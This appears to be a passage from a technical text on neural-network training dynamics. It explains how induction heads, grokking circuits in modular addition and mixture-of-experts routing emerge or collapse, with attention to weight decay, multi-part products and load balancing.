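An experimenter can measure how much a missing part slows the others by supplying it in finished form and training the rest. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), using transformers made of two attention layers, the second with eight heads. They held chosen activations (the numbers a network computes on its way to an output) at their ideal values throughout training, a technique they call clamping.

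Their task uses Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two characters, each followed by a label, and then shows one of the two again. The model has to give that character's label. There are five possible labels, and they change at random from one sequence to the next, so the model cannot memorise which label goes with which character and has to look it up in the context. The main runs used 50 characters, which gave 78,400 distinct training sequences.

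The model's accuracy first rose from 20 per cent, the level of random guessing, to 50 per cent. It had learned that the answer is one of the two labels in the context and gave each about half the probability. One would expect this from a model that averages over the context and copies the labels it finds, but cannot yet match characters. Accuracy stayed at this plateau for a long time, then the loss fell abruptly and accuracy reached 99.99 per cent. The finished model also handled new characters and new pairs of labels, so it had learned a general method.

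Several second-layer heads ended up doing the same job. With only the strongest one switched on, the model still got 98 per cent right, and the other heads together did about as well without it. Singh and colleagues then trained the network with only one second-layer head active throughout, testing each of the eight heads in turn. Every head learned the task, though later than the full network did. The head that learned fastest alone was also the strongest in the full network, as the lottery ticket explanation predicts. The rest of the order did not match. The second head to emerge in the full network was one of the slower ones when trained alone, so its starting weights did not determine its place in the order. Singh and colleagues suggest that the strongest head, once formed, may have helped the second one form.

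The clamping experiments kept only the fastest second-layer head and divided the circuit into three subcircuits. One, in the first layer, attends to the previous token and copies it. The matching subcircuit compares the final character with these copies, and the copying subcircuit carries the chosen label to the output.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
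| Nothing | First layer, matching, copying | Abrupt fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| First layer | Matching, copying | Abrupt fall lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying | First layer, matching | Small plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential decline |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential decline |

These figures measure only how long the loss took to fall, not the wait before it. They still show how strongly the subcircuits depend on one another. The loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly when two or more subcircuits were left to learn, but the plateau essentially disappeared when only one was left.

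Singh and colleagues reproduce this pattern in a toy model that learns three vectors *a*, *b* and *c* through their product. The gradient on each vector contains the other two as factors. If *b* and *c* are already learned, *a* gets a full-strength gradient at the first step and approaches its target exponentially. If only *c* is learned, *a* and *b* each get a weak gradient until the other grows.

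Perfecting the first layer's attention pattern alone barely changed the shape of the loss curve. The shape changed more once the model was also given what the first layer copies, separated from the other information at the same position. The short context may explain this. With only five tokens in each sequence, attention from a label to its character is never very weak. An untrained head at the label already gives the character half of its attention if the pair comes first, and a quarter if it comes second.

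Clamping also explains why adding characters or labels to the training set delayed the full circuit. More characters slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. Singh and colleagues infer that a larger vocabulary may delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder.

A plateau alone cannot show whether the gradient on a part is zero or merely weak. But the unclamped network got past the plateau both with all eight heads and with any one of them alone, which would be odd if progress depended on a rare accident.

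### How long the parts wait for each other

The Omniglot task uses five-token sequences, so it doesn't show how the wait grows with context length. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked this out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* for a similar task, in which *N* item-label pairs are followed by a query item. All items and labels are random vectors. The network has two attention layers and a linear output layer, and every weight starts at zero.

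Muşat and colleagues prove that under the population gradient, the weights of this network can move in only 19 directions, however large it is. Three of these matter. The first, with strength α, makes each label attend to the item before it, which is the previous-token step. The second, with strength β, makes the query attend to the label whose recorded item matches. The third, with strength γ, copies the retrieved label to the output. When they let only these three change, the circuit formed in nearly the same way and slightly faster, so the other 16 directions don't help it form.

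At the start, only γ has a gradient. The untrained attention layers return the average of the whole context, which contains the right label, so passing this average on is slightly better than predicting nothing. The gradient is proportional to 1/N because the right label is one of N labels. Once γ has grown, β also receives a gradient. The untrained first layer passes each label a weak trace of its own item, which contributes another factor of 1/N, so the gradient on β is of order 1/N². Once β and γ have both grown, α receives a strong gradient and grows quickly.

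The previous-token step, which comes first when the finished circuit runs, is therefore the last to form. The order resembles the one in ControlNet, where the layer nearest the output also changed first and let gradients through to the rest. Muşat and colleagues prove that the time the whole circuit takes to form is proportional to the square of the context length, N. They assume gradient flow, mutually perpendicular inputs, and that only the three strengths can change. In their simulations, formation time also approached a quadratic curve.

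Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, measured the wait in a more ordinary two-layer transformer, trained with Adam on a similar recall task. The wait grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it nearly five times as long. It also grew as the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. The loss dropped only once, and both attention layers sharpened at the same time. This is compatible with the strict order in the theory, where α and β both take a time proportional to N².

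Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the high exponent comes from two attention patterns that must form jointly, each of which adds about one power of *N*. They support this with a simpler model that contains just one attention pattern and one weight matrix. Only one of *T* tokens matters for the answer, and each token is a vector of *d* numbers. Let *w* measure how well the weight matrix has learned to use the right token, and let *a* measure how far the attention score of that token exceeds the others. Near the start,

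dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d),  da/dt = w/(T√d).

When both are zero, only *w* has a nonzero gradient. Once *w* is positive, *a* starts to grow, which makes *w* grow faster. Both soon grow exponentially at a rate of 1/(T√d), so the plateau lasts for a time roughly proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor. The 1 in the first equation comes from untrained attention, which gives the right token a share of 1/T. Without that 1, *w* and *a* would stay at zero if they started there.

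Repetition can shorten the plateau in two ways. If the relevant token occurs *B* times in the context, untrained attention gives it *B* times the weight, and in this model the plateau shrinks by the same factor. If a token is repeated across training examples, the weight matrix quickly learns to handle that token. Attention then learns where that token is, and the matrix can learn all the other tokens with attention already in place. With *d* = 256 and the repeated token in one example out of ten, the formula for the plateau gives a little over half its usual length.

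In the recall task, Zucchet and colleagues found that repetition within the context made the circuit form up to four times sooner, and repetition across examples up to two times sooner. Both speedups held when they tested the model on data without repeats. Too much repetition was harmful, because if the query item often occurs several times in the context, a model can do well by choosing the most frequent value, and then it fails when there are no repeats.

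### A rival strategy that shares a layer

So far the task has left the model only one way to succeed. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) uses a task that allows two. The training data had 12,800 classes of Omniglot characters, with 20 handwritten examples of each, and every class kept the same label throughout training. One of the two characters in the context always belonged to the same class as the query. The model could use an induction circuit to find the matching character and copy its label, or it could memorise the label of each class, look for that label in the context and copy it from there.

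The model first used the induction circuit, but with longer training the memory strategy slowly replaced it, until the model no longer learned from the context by induction. Both strategies used almost the same second layer, whose heads attend to a label and copy it. The change was in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began to attend to their own position. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier snapshots of the network, the snapshots behaved almost as before, except for those from the initial plateau.

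They then removed the memory strategy by assigning labels at random in every sequence. The network got stuck on a long plateau, even though induction no longer had a competitor. When they supplied the second layer and the output weights from the end of the earlier run, it learned induction quickly. The slower memory strategy had been helping to build a part that induction also needs.

Those supplied weights came from a network that had gone through an induction phase, so induction might have shaped them. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with weights from a network trained only on data where induction does not work. Induction still formed with weights taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences, but not with earlier or later ones. Early on, the second layer was presumably not yet useful, and the later weights had probably become too specialised.

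This is the same kind of staircase that made parities learnable. A second layer that finds and copies labels lowers the loss through the memory strategy, so it can form before a previous-token head does. Once it has formed, it can use the previous-token head's output.

The memory strategy helps induction only up to a point. When Singh and colleagues trained a network until the memory strategy was complete and then switched to data that allow both strategies, induction never appeared. When the memory strategy was less complete at the switch, induction appeared for a while and then faded. Their mathematical model has two products, *abc* for induction and *dbc* for memory, which share the factors *b* and *c*. The factors *a* and *d* compete for the first layer, so the loss includes a penalty when both are large. Since *d* has more numbers to learn, *a* grows first. But *dbc* gives a slightly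 lower final loss, so *d* eventually pushes *a* back to zero. The gradient therefore first increases *a* and later decreases it, even though *b* and *c* remain in place.

Under the same model, one way to keep the induction circuit is to include the exact query image in the context, not just another drawing of the same character. This makes matching easier and removes induction's disadvantage. With such data, the circuit formed and persisted, and it showed no sign of fading in a larger 12-layer network.

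### Does ordinary text pose the barrier?

In ordinary text, a previous-token head is useful by itself. If the current token is "York", the information that "New" came before it helps the model predict "City". A head that copies earlier tokens without matching is also useful, because words that have occurred once in a text tend to occur again. Training on natural language could therefore build the two halves of the circuit for separate reasons, and then only need to connect them. Nanda and colleagues considered this evolutionary explanation.

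Olsson and colleagues supplied the previous-token step by building the previous token's contribution directly into the attention computation. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts, the abrupt improvement in in-context learning then came earlier in models with several layers, and one-layer models acquired an ability that they otherwise never develop. If models already had the step because it is useful on its own, supplying it should have saved little time. So the need to learn this step was delaying the circuit even on natural text. The step's independent use may lower the barrier, but it does not remove it.

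Artificial text can test whether induction heads form when previous-token heads have no other use. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, generated training text in which each token's probability depends only on the token directly before it, then added repeated pairs. A previous-token head supplies the token before the current one, which helps predict the next token in this text only through the repeats. Induction heads still formed whenever the repeats were frequent and reliable enough.

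In the experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads did not form, by the main measure, when each token was independent of the one before it, even with very frequent and reliable repeats. This does not necessarily conflict with the results of Nanda and colleagues, who also used sequences of independent tokens but repeated whole stretches rather than pairs. Other measures also detected partial induction-like behaviour in some of Aoyama and colleagues' failed runs. Dependence between neighbouring tokens therefore seems to help without being strictly necessary.

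Induction heads also fail to form when even a finished circuit would hardly lower the loss. On natural text, none formed within a billion training tokens when the context was 16 tokens or shorter, since such short passages contain few repeated pairs. To find the limit, Aoyama and colleagues used 64-token sequences and varied the frequency of repetition (the share of tokens that have occurred earlier in the sequence) and its reliability (the chance that the same token follows again). By their fitted formula, induction heads need a reliability of about 37 per cent when the frequency is 10 per cent, and about 89 per cent when it is 1 per cent. A circuit that lowers the loss so little also gets a weaker gradient, so some of these runs might have succeeded with more training.

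On natural text, longer contexts made induction heads form after fewer updates, but in the recall tasks they caused long delays. Doubling the context reduced the number of updates by about 35 per cent. Aoyama and colleagues explain that a longer context makes the right token harder to find but also gives each update more tokens and more repeated pairs to learn from. In their language models, the benefits outweighed the difficulty. Doubling the context still raised the number of tokens needed by about 30 per cent.

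Their results also suggest that the circuit does not depend on lucky noise. With larger batches, which make the gradient less noisy, the heads formed after fewer updates. They trained models with three random seeds for each of six combinations of batch and context size, and the timing barely varied between seeds. Model size made no significant difference to when the heads formed, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. A random search would have produced more variation between seeds, and should have benefited from the extra heads in larger models.

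*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced the growth of induction heads in a language model to individual training examples. The influential examples were spread evenly throughout training, although the heads appeared abruptly. Influential examples from long before or after the transition helped more than random ones when moved into it. The heads kept developing even when 95 per cent of the examples in the critical window were masked. The circuit therefore seems to have formed in response to data present throughout training rather than to a special batch.

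## Weight decay in modular addition and in products of several parts

In most of the induction-head experiments, the model kept making errors until the circuit formed, and those errors drove the circuit's growth. A network that sees a small training set many times can instead eliminate its errors by memorising the answers, and the gradient on a half-built circuit then fades. Weight decay, a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero in proportion to its size, can keep this gradient from fading. But it also shrinks parts that are not yet useful, so it can prevent a circuit from forming.

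### A circuit that adds on a circle

The main transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied add modulo 113, so they give the remainder of a + b after division by 113. They treat each number as an angle. For a frequency *f*, let w = 2πf/113. The embedding, which turns each input token into a vector, supplies the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The attention heads and neurons multiply these waves, which gives

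cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

and a matching sine. The output layer combines the results with waves of its own, so each candidate answer *c* gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This score is highest when *c* is correct.

A single frequency barely distinguishes some wrong answers from the correct one. At f = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, nearly as much as the correct answer. At f = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. The main network used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when they removed these five from its output, and that its loss fell by 70 per cent when they removed everything else.

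For each frequency, the input waves, the multiplication and the output waves depend on one another. An input wave at frequency 14 does not help compute the sum unless the neurons multiply it and the output layer has a wave at the same frequency.

### Memorising the training pairs

There are 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and the main runs trained on 30 per cent of them. Each step used the whole training set, so one epoch (a pass through the data) was one step. The networks memorised the training pairs within about 1,400 epochs, but got almost no other pairs right until around epoch 10,000. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

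Memorising weakens the gradient on the circuit because the gradient from each training pair is proportional to the remaining error. If the network gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, the gradient on that answer's score is p − 1. At the start, *p* is about 1/113, so the gradient is −0.99. Once the network has memorised the pair and *p* is 0.999, the gradient is −0.001, which makes the pair's effect on the circuit's parts about a thousand times smaller.

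The circuit nevertheless grew during the delay. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the training loss hardly changed but depended more and more on the five frequencies, and the sum of the squared weights fell. The network was gradually shifting from memorised answers to the circuit. It shed the memorised answers only afterwards, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the loss on unseen pairs dropped suddenly.

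Whether this happened depended on the amount of data and on the weight decay:

| Modulus | Training pairs | Weight decay | Unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 10 or 20% | 1 | No generalisation within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30 to 50% | 1 | Generalisation after a delay |
| 113 | 60% or more | 1 | Generalisation at once |
| 113 | 30% | 0 | No generalisation |
| 53 | 30% | 1 | No generalisation |
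| 53 | 30% | 5 | Generalisation after a delay |
| 401 | 5 or 10% | 1 | No generalisation |
| 401 | 20% | 1 | Generalisation at once |

In the run without weight decay, the training loss never came to depend on the key frequencies, so the circuit apparently did not form. Weaker decay generally slowed generalisation. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, could replace weight decay. All three runs generalised when it switched off 20 or 50 per cent of the neurons. Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares did not work at any of the three strengths that Nanda and colleagues tried.

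They suggest that memorising needs more total weight as the number of pairs grows, while the circuit needs about the same weight however many pairs there are. For a given training loss, the circuit then needs less weight than memorising only if there are enough pairs. Thirty per cent of the pairs is 3,831 for modulus 113 but only 843 for modulus 53, so memorising takes less weight for modulus 53 and a stronger penalty is needed to favour the circuit. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the order of the results.

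Weight decay helps in this way only when training repeats its data. When Nanda and colleagues trained a network on five-digit addition with new sums at every step, it had nothing to memorise, and the losses on training and test sums fell together. When they used only 700 training examples, the test loss again fell later than the training loss.

### How weight decay preserves an error to learn from

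A model with one feature shows why a penalty can help. Suppose that an output weight *v* has to turn a feature of strength *h* into the target 1, with loss

½(1 − hv)² + ½λv².

For a fixed *h*, the best *v* is h/(h² + λ), which leaves an error of λ/(h² + λ). With *h* = 1 and λ = 0.01, the error is about 0.01. With λ = 0, the error is zero and the feature receives no gradient.

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) derives the same result for a whole layer. In a wide two-layer network with squared error, the output layer first memorises the training pairs using the hidden layer's random features. The gradient that then reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the weight decay. In Tian's experiments, networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs for addition modulo 71 generalised with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not with zero decay.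 The remaining gradient shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider, and vanishes in the limit of infinite width.

The hidden layer also receives a useful gradient before the output layer has fitted the data. Tian shows that random output weights add noise to this early gradient, and that starting them at zero makes learning faster, by up to ten times in deeper networks with little data. LoRA and ReZero also benefit from starting one factor of a product at exactly zero.

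Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, give an equation for how features grow after memorisation. Let Λ measure how easily small changes to the weights can change the network's output along one wave of the task. With several simplifications, including that the waves do not interact, they obtain

dΛ/dt = 2λ [ ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ ],

where *y* is the size of that wave in the correct answers and *a* is how strongly the remaining error reinforces the feature. The factor λ in front means that weaker decay makes everything slower. But λ also limits how far the feature can grow. If ay = 1, Λ settles at 0.99 for λ = 0.01, at 0.41 for λ = 1 and at 0.10 for λ = 5. If generalisation requires Λ to reach 0.5, it will not happen with λ above 0.75, however long training continues.

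Pracher and colleagues tested this on 7,560 small networks learning addition modulo 23, each with a different combination of learning rate and weight decay. When both were small, networks had memorised the training pairs but still not generalised after 24,000 updates. Among those that generalised, the delay was roughly proportional to 1/(learning rate × decay), as predicted. Very strong decay prevented networks from fitting even the training pairs. A grid of 1,890 transformers gave similar results. The timing does not prove that features were growing, because linear models with fixed features, which Pracher and colleagues cite, show the same relationship. In a separate run modulo 97, however, they saw wave patterns sharpen long after the network had memorised its training pairs.

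Changing the loss function can also preserve the gradient, without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace part of the failure without decay to rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number below about 10⁻⁷ to 1 leaves 1 unchanged. Once the correct answer's score for a pair leads all the others by about 16, the computer rounds the loss on that pair to exactly zero, and the gradient on the correct score becomes zero too. When they replaced the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly, networks trained on 40 per cent of the pairs modulo 113 generalised without any regulariser, even though their weights grew.

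They also found that after memorisation, most of the gradient scaled up the existing answers, which lowers the loss without changing any prediction. An optimiser that removed this component made networks generalise with almost no delay. So in these networks the gradient towards a general solution was weak after memorisation, and rounding reduced it to zero.

Making memorisation harder also worked. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-bit code instead of its own separate input, the network learned training and test pairs at the same time without regularisation.

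### Which frequencies grow

A network can learn addition modulo 113 using any of 56 frequencies, and Nanda and colleagues found that networks with different random starts used different ones. Tian explains this by showing that, while the hidden neurons learn independently, each one climbs a function that measures how well its output matches the labels. For a squaring nonlinearity and an odd modulus, the peaks of this function are single frequencies, all equally high. The starting weights therefore determine which frequencies the neurons learn, as He and colleagues also found.

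Once some neurons have learned their frequencies, the gradient on the others changes. Tian proves that the only remaining peaks are at frequencies the network still lacks. This helps the network learn several frequencies, although each neuron learns independently at first.

The peaks survive only if training includes enough pairs, on the order of M log M for modulus *M*. With too few, peaks that correspond to memorised pairs can replace them. By this rule, a threshold of 20 to 30 per cent of all pairs at modulus 113 should fall to about 7 to 11 per cent at modulus 401. In Nanda and colleagues' runs it was between 10 and 20 per cent, which is fairly close for a theory of a simpler network. The theory also suggests that in some of the runs that failed with little data, the gradient may have led away from the circuit rather than slowly towards it.

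He et al. describe what happens when the training set leaves out some pairs. The missing pairs disturb the competition between frequencies, so neurons first memorise the data using mixtures of frequencies. Weight decay later removes the extra ones.

Decay can also eliminate the useful ones. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, analyse a network with separate weights for the two input numbers. In each neuron, one frequency has a strength *u* in the weights for the first number, *v* in those for the second and *z* in the output weights. When all the weights are small and the phases match, their equations reduce to

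du/dt = Cvz − λu,

with corresponding equations for *v* and *z*, where *C* is a constant. If the three strengths are equal, each grows only if it is above λ/C. Below that, the decay is an opposing gradient. This does not contradict the results of Pracher and colleagues, because the equation describes the start of training, when the error is still large and decay only holds the waves back.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. The networks trained on 80 per cent of the pairs, and a tenth of those had random labels. Without weight decay, the networks memorised all the training labels, including the random ones, and got no test pairs right. With a decay of 0.0001, they still memorised the random labels but also generalised. With 0.0005, they generalised and ignored the random labels. Doubling the decay to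 0.001 stopped them from learning at all, so the circuit did not form.

### Products of two, three and four parts

The threshold in Wang and colleagues' equation comes from the number of factors. Suppose that *k* parts lower the loss only through their product, whose target is 1, and that each part carries a penalty of λ/2 times its square. If all the parts equal *s*, the loss is

L = ½(1 − sᵏ)² + (kλ/2)s².

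The gradient on each part contains the product of the other k − 1, so gradient descent gives

ds/dt = sᵏ⁻¹(1 − sᵏ) − λs = s [ sᵏ⁻²(1 − sᵏ) − λ ].

For positive *s*, the parts grow only if

sᵏ⁻²(1 − sᵏ) > λ.

When k = 2, the factor sᵏ⁻² is 1, so the condition becomes 1 − s² > λ. Any small *s* satisfies this if λ is below 1. The useful push and the decay are both proportional to *s*, so shrinking the parts does not change which is stronger. Zero is a saddle point, as in the two-part example without weight decay.

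When *k* is 3 or more, sᵏ⁻² shrinks to zero along with *s*, so for any positive λ there is a size below which the decay is stronger. Zero is then a local minimum. Its total loss is higher than that of the finished product, as long as finishing the product lowers the loss by more than the penalty adds. With k = 3 and λ = 0.01, for example, the total loss is 0.5 at zero and about 0.015 when the parts are complete.

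| Number of parts | Size needed to grow, λ = 0.01 | Time to escape from s = 0.01, λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | any | 5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| 6 | 0.32 | 25 million |

The escape times without decay are the same as for a neuron learning a hidden direction with information exponent *k*, because the equations have the same form. These times also explain the thresholds, since decay alone shrinks a part substantially in about 1/λ units of time, here 100. Four parts of size 0.01 would need 5,000 units to escape, so they shrink to almost nothing long before they can speed up one another's growth.

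When λ exceeds 1 for two parts, 0.47 for three or 0.38 for four, decay is too strong for the parts to grow from any starting size. Even a product that has already been learned shrinks to zero.

The barrier around zero is very low. For three parts with λ = 0.01, the loss rises by only 0.0000005 as the parts move away from zero, so independent noise of ordinary size would easily carry them over the barrier. But in a product, as in LoRA, the batch noise shrinks with the parts. At s = 0.01, it is 10,000 times smaller than at s = 1. With a step size of 0.01 and noise of size 1 at full strength, Kramers's formula gives a waiting-time factor of about e to the power 10,000. The formula assumes constant noise, so it is only a rough guide here, but it shows that batch noise would practically never carry the parts over the barrier.

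The outcome is very different if one of the three parts is already complete and the other two are at 0.01. Those two behave like a pair, which can grow from any starting size, and they take about 5 units of time to grow. Decay removes only about 5 per cent of the completed part in that time. A part that has formed for another reason can therefore turn a local minimum into a brief slowdown.

### Deep linear networks

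Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, prove that the same change occurs between two and three factors in networks of any width. They study networks without a nonlinearity, which multiply the input by one weight matrix after another to produce a single number. With one hidden layer, and so two factors, setting all weights to zero gives the global minimum if the relationship between inputs and labels is weaker than the decay, and a saddle point otherwise. With two or more hidden layers, zero is a local minimum for any positive decay and any data.

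Weight decay causes this. *Depth Creates No Bad Local Minima* (2017) proves that, without a penalty and under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum of a deep linear network with squared error is global. The paper also cites an earlier result that networks with more than one hidden layer have saddle points without any downward curvature. These correspond to the flat point at zero in a product of three or more parts. Decay adds upward curvature there in every direction, which turns the flat point into a minimum.

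Ziyin and colleagues also estimate how far from this minimum the weights can start and still shrink towards zero. As in the calculation above, this distance grows as (λ/c) to the power 1/(k − 2), where *c* is the strength of the relationship in the data. An ordinary random start can therefore fall within this distance when the relationship is weak. They trained nonlinear networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons from a standard random start, on tasks with relationships of different strengths. When the relationship was weak enough, the networks became stuck at zero, whether they used ReLU or a smooth nonlinearity, but linear regression on the same tasks did not.

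Long products are slow to train even without weight decay. *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2018) proves that for a chain of *k* layers, each a single weight, gradient descent from standard random starts typically needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with *k*. If each weight comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average size is about 0.8. The average size of a product of 50 such weights is about 0.00001, and the gradient on each weight is similarly small.

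Starting every weight near 1 avoids this at first, but not if the product has to become negative. All the weights then shrink together, and once they are somewhat below 1 their product is tiny. Training almost stops until one weight crosses zero. Shamir also proves that, under slightly different conditions, gradient descent eventually reaches a solution in a number of steps at most roughly exponential in *k*. In practice, this makes long chains infeasible to train but only slows training for short ones.

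### Why ordinary networks mostly avoid this region

Shamir's theorem depends on layers that are one weight wide. In a wide layer, standard starting weights are individually small, but each output sums many weighted inputs, so a signal stays about the same size from layer to layer. In a linear network 1,000 neurons wide, random variation typically changes a signal's size by only about 16 per cent over 50 layers. But Shamir found signs of the exponential slowdown in some experiments with wider layers, so width does not fully protect against it.

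Residual connections help more directly. With such a connection, a layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. In a chain of single weights, each factor *s* becomes 1 + s, and for three layers the product is

(1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)(1 + s₃) = 1 + s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₁s₂ + s₁s₃ + s₂s₃ + s₁s₂s₃.

When all the layers are at zero, each still has a gradient, because s₁, s₂ and s₃ each also appear in a term without the others. Weight decay now pulls a layer towards passing its input on unchanged, which doesn't harm the other layers. Tian adds that a residual connection carries the clean gradient from the top of the network directly to the lower layers, whereas without one it would pass through many random layers.

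Strong weight decay can also make image networks with residual connections fail. Ziyin and colleagues point out that these networks contain some layers without such a connection, where the width changes. They count about five in ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network. When they increased the weight decay far enough, ResNet18's accuracy on small photographs fell to that of a model that had learned nothing.

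Residual connections also don't help a circuit that lowers the loss only through the last term, s₁s₂s₃. Its parts still depend on one another, and although the layers have normal weights, those weights may overlap only slightly with the useful directions. In 1,000 dimensions, a typical random overlap is about 0.03. If the circuit's full benefit is as large as in the calculation above, three parts of that size can grow when λ is below 0.03, four when it is below 0.001, and six when it is below 0.000001.

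These limits apply to plain gradient descent with the penalty in the loss. Nanda and colleagues used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient, so their decay of 1 is not comparable to λ = 1 here. Adam rescales gradients, so a weight whose gradient is tiny but always has the same sign still moves by about the full learning rate η at each step. The decay removes only ηλs, so a small part can grow even when it is one of many factors. In a real network, the same weights are also used in other computations, and much of this advantage disappears if the gradients from those computations dominate the rescaling.

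## Routers and experts: when an untrained partner does harm

Weight decay works against a half-built circuit through a penalty that engineers add to the loss. The task itself can also work against a part if its untrained partner makes the output worse. The cost *c* in the two-part example stood for this harm. The clearest practical case is the mixture-of-experts model. OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek have all built language models of this kind, according to *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2025).

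In such a model, some layers contain many small networks, called experts, in place of a single large one. A router scores every expert for each token and sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores. An expert and its router score are a part and its partner, because the expert helps only if the router selects it, and selecting it helps only if its output is useful.

### How an expert falls behind

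Suppose a layer has two experts with outputs E₁ and E₂, and the router gives them weights *p* and 1 − *p*. The layer's output is

y = pE₁ + (1 − p)E₂,  p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where *z* is the first expert's score minus the second's. With *g* for the gradient of the loss with respect to *y*, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = p(1 − p) g·(E₁ − E₂).

The sign of the gradient on *z* depends only on which expert's output would lower the loss more. If the target is 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the untrained experts output 0.2 and −0.2, then at equal weights *y* is 0, *g* is −1, and the gradient on *z* is −0.1. Gradient descent therefore raises the first expert's score relative to the second's, although neither expert has learned anything.

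The gradient on each expert's weights is multiplied by its router weight. When the first expert's router weight *p* is 0.9, it receives nine times as strong a training signal as an equally good second expert would. It improves faster, which widens the gap in quality and raises *p* further. The second expert's gradient still points towards a useful form, but it keeps getting weaker because the router's gradient shifts weight to the first expert.

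With more than two experts, the router drops those with low scores altogether. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows that when the router does not select an expert for a token, the expert's row of router weights gets no gradient from that token. The expert itself gets none either, because it had no effect on the output. So once an opposing gradient has pushed an expert out, it stays out unless changes elsewhere in the network bring it back.

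### What collapse costs

Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017) found in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* that their router tended to choose the same few experts. The router in one of their language models chose four of 256 experts for each token. With nothing done to balance the load, the busiest expert handled 17.8 times the average load, or about 28 per cent of all tokens instead of 1.6 per cent. The load was as uneven as if about 25 experts had shared the work equally and the rest had done nothing.

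The model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss) was 39.8, compared with 35.6 when the experts were balanced. A balanced model with only 32 experts reached 39.7, so the unbalanced model had lost most of the benefit of its extra experts. The collapse was far from total, though, since a model with four experts had a perplexity of 45.0.

To prevent collapse, Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty on unequal use. They summed the weights that the router gave each expert over a batch, divided the standard deviation of these sums by their mean, and squared the result. For the two experts above, if all tokens are alike, the penalty is w(2p − 1)², where *w* sets its strength. Gradient descent then moves *z* in proportion to

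p(1 − p)[a − 4w(2p − 1)],

where *a* is the first expert's advantage, −g·(E₁ − E₂), which was 0.4 in the example. If *a* stays at 0.4 and *w* is 0.2, the push stops at p = 0.75. The weaker expert keeps a quarter of the weight and goes on learning, which should reduce *a*. If *w* is below 0.1, the penalty never cancels the advantage and *p* approaches 1.

A second penalty evened out the number of tokens per expert. Without it, one expert could receive a few tokens with large weights and another could receive many tokens with small ones. Either penalty alone brought perplexity down to 35.6 or 35.7. With both at a strength of 0.1, the busiest expert handled only 1.14 times the average load.

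Adding random noise to the router's scores did not prevent the collapse. All the models in this comparison had this noise, and the router's weights started at zero, so at first the noise alone determined which experts the router chose. Every expert therefore had some early training, but the loop still developed when there was no penalty.

Later work found the same problem in transformers. *OLMoE* (2024) compared training with and without a balancing loss and found that using one led to lower training and validation losses after only a few billion tokens. Without it, most experts in the first layer became "dead weights" that took up memory but processed almost nothing.

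### Balancing without an extra gradient

*Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) points out that a strong balancing loss can itself harm the main task when its gradient conflicts with specialisation. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some experts may warrant more tokens than others, while the hardware runs best when all have equal loads.

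*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduced an alternative that DeepSeek later used for its V3 and V4 models. The router adds a bias to each expert's score when choosing experts. After every batch, the training program lowers an expert's bias by a small amount, typically 0.001, if the expert received more than its share of tokens, and raises it by the same amount if it received fewer. An underused expert whose score is 0.1 below that of an overused one catches up in 50 steps if the scores themselves don't change. The bias doesn't depend on the expert's quality, so it can bring back an expert that receives no gradient.

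Ahrac and colleagues compared these methods in models with a billion parameters, trained on 50 billion tokens. The router chose six of 64 experts for each token. They also built a router without trained weights. It represents each expert by a running average of the inputs that expert has received, and sends each token to the experts whose averages are most similar to it. It uses the same kind of bias to even out the load.

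| Study | Balancing method | Load on the busiest expert, relative to the average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues | None | 17.8 | 39.8 |
| Shazeer and colleagues | Two balancing losses | 1.14 | 35.6 |
| Ahrac and colleagues | Balancing loss | 1.53 | 15.09 |
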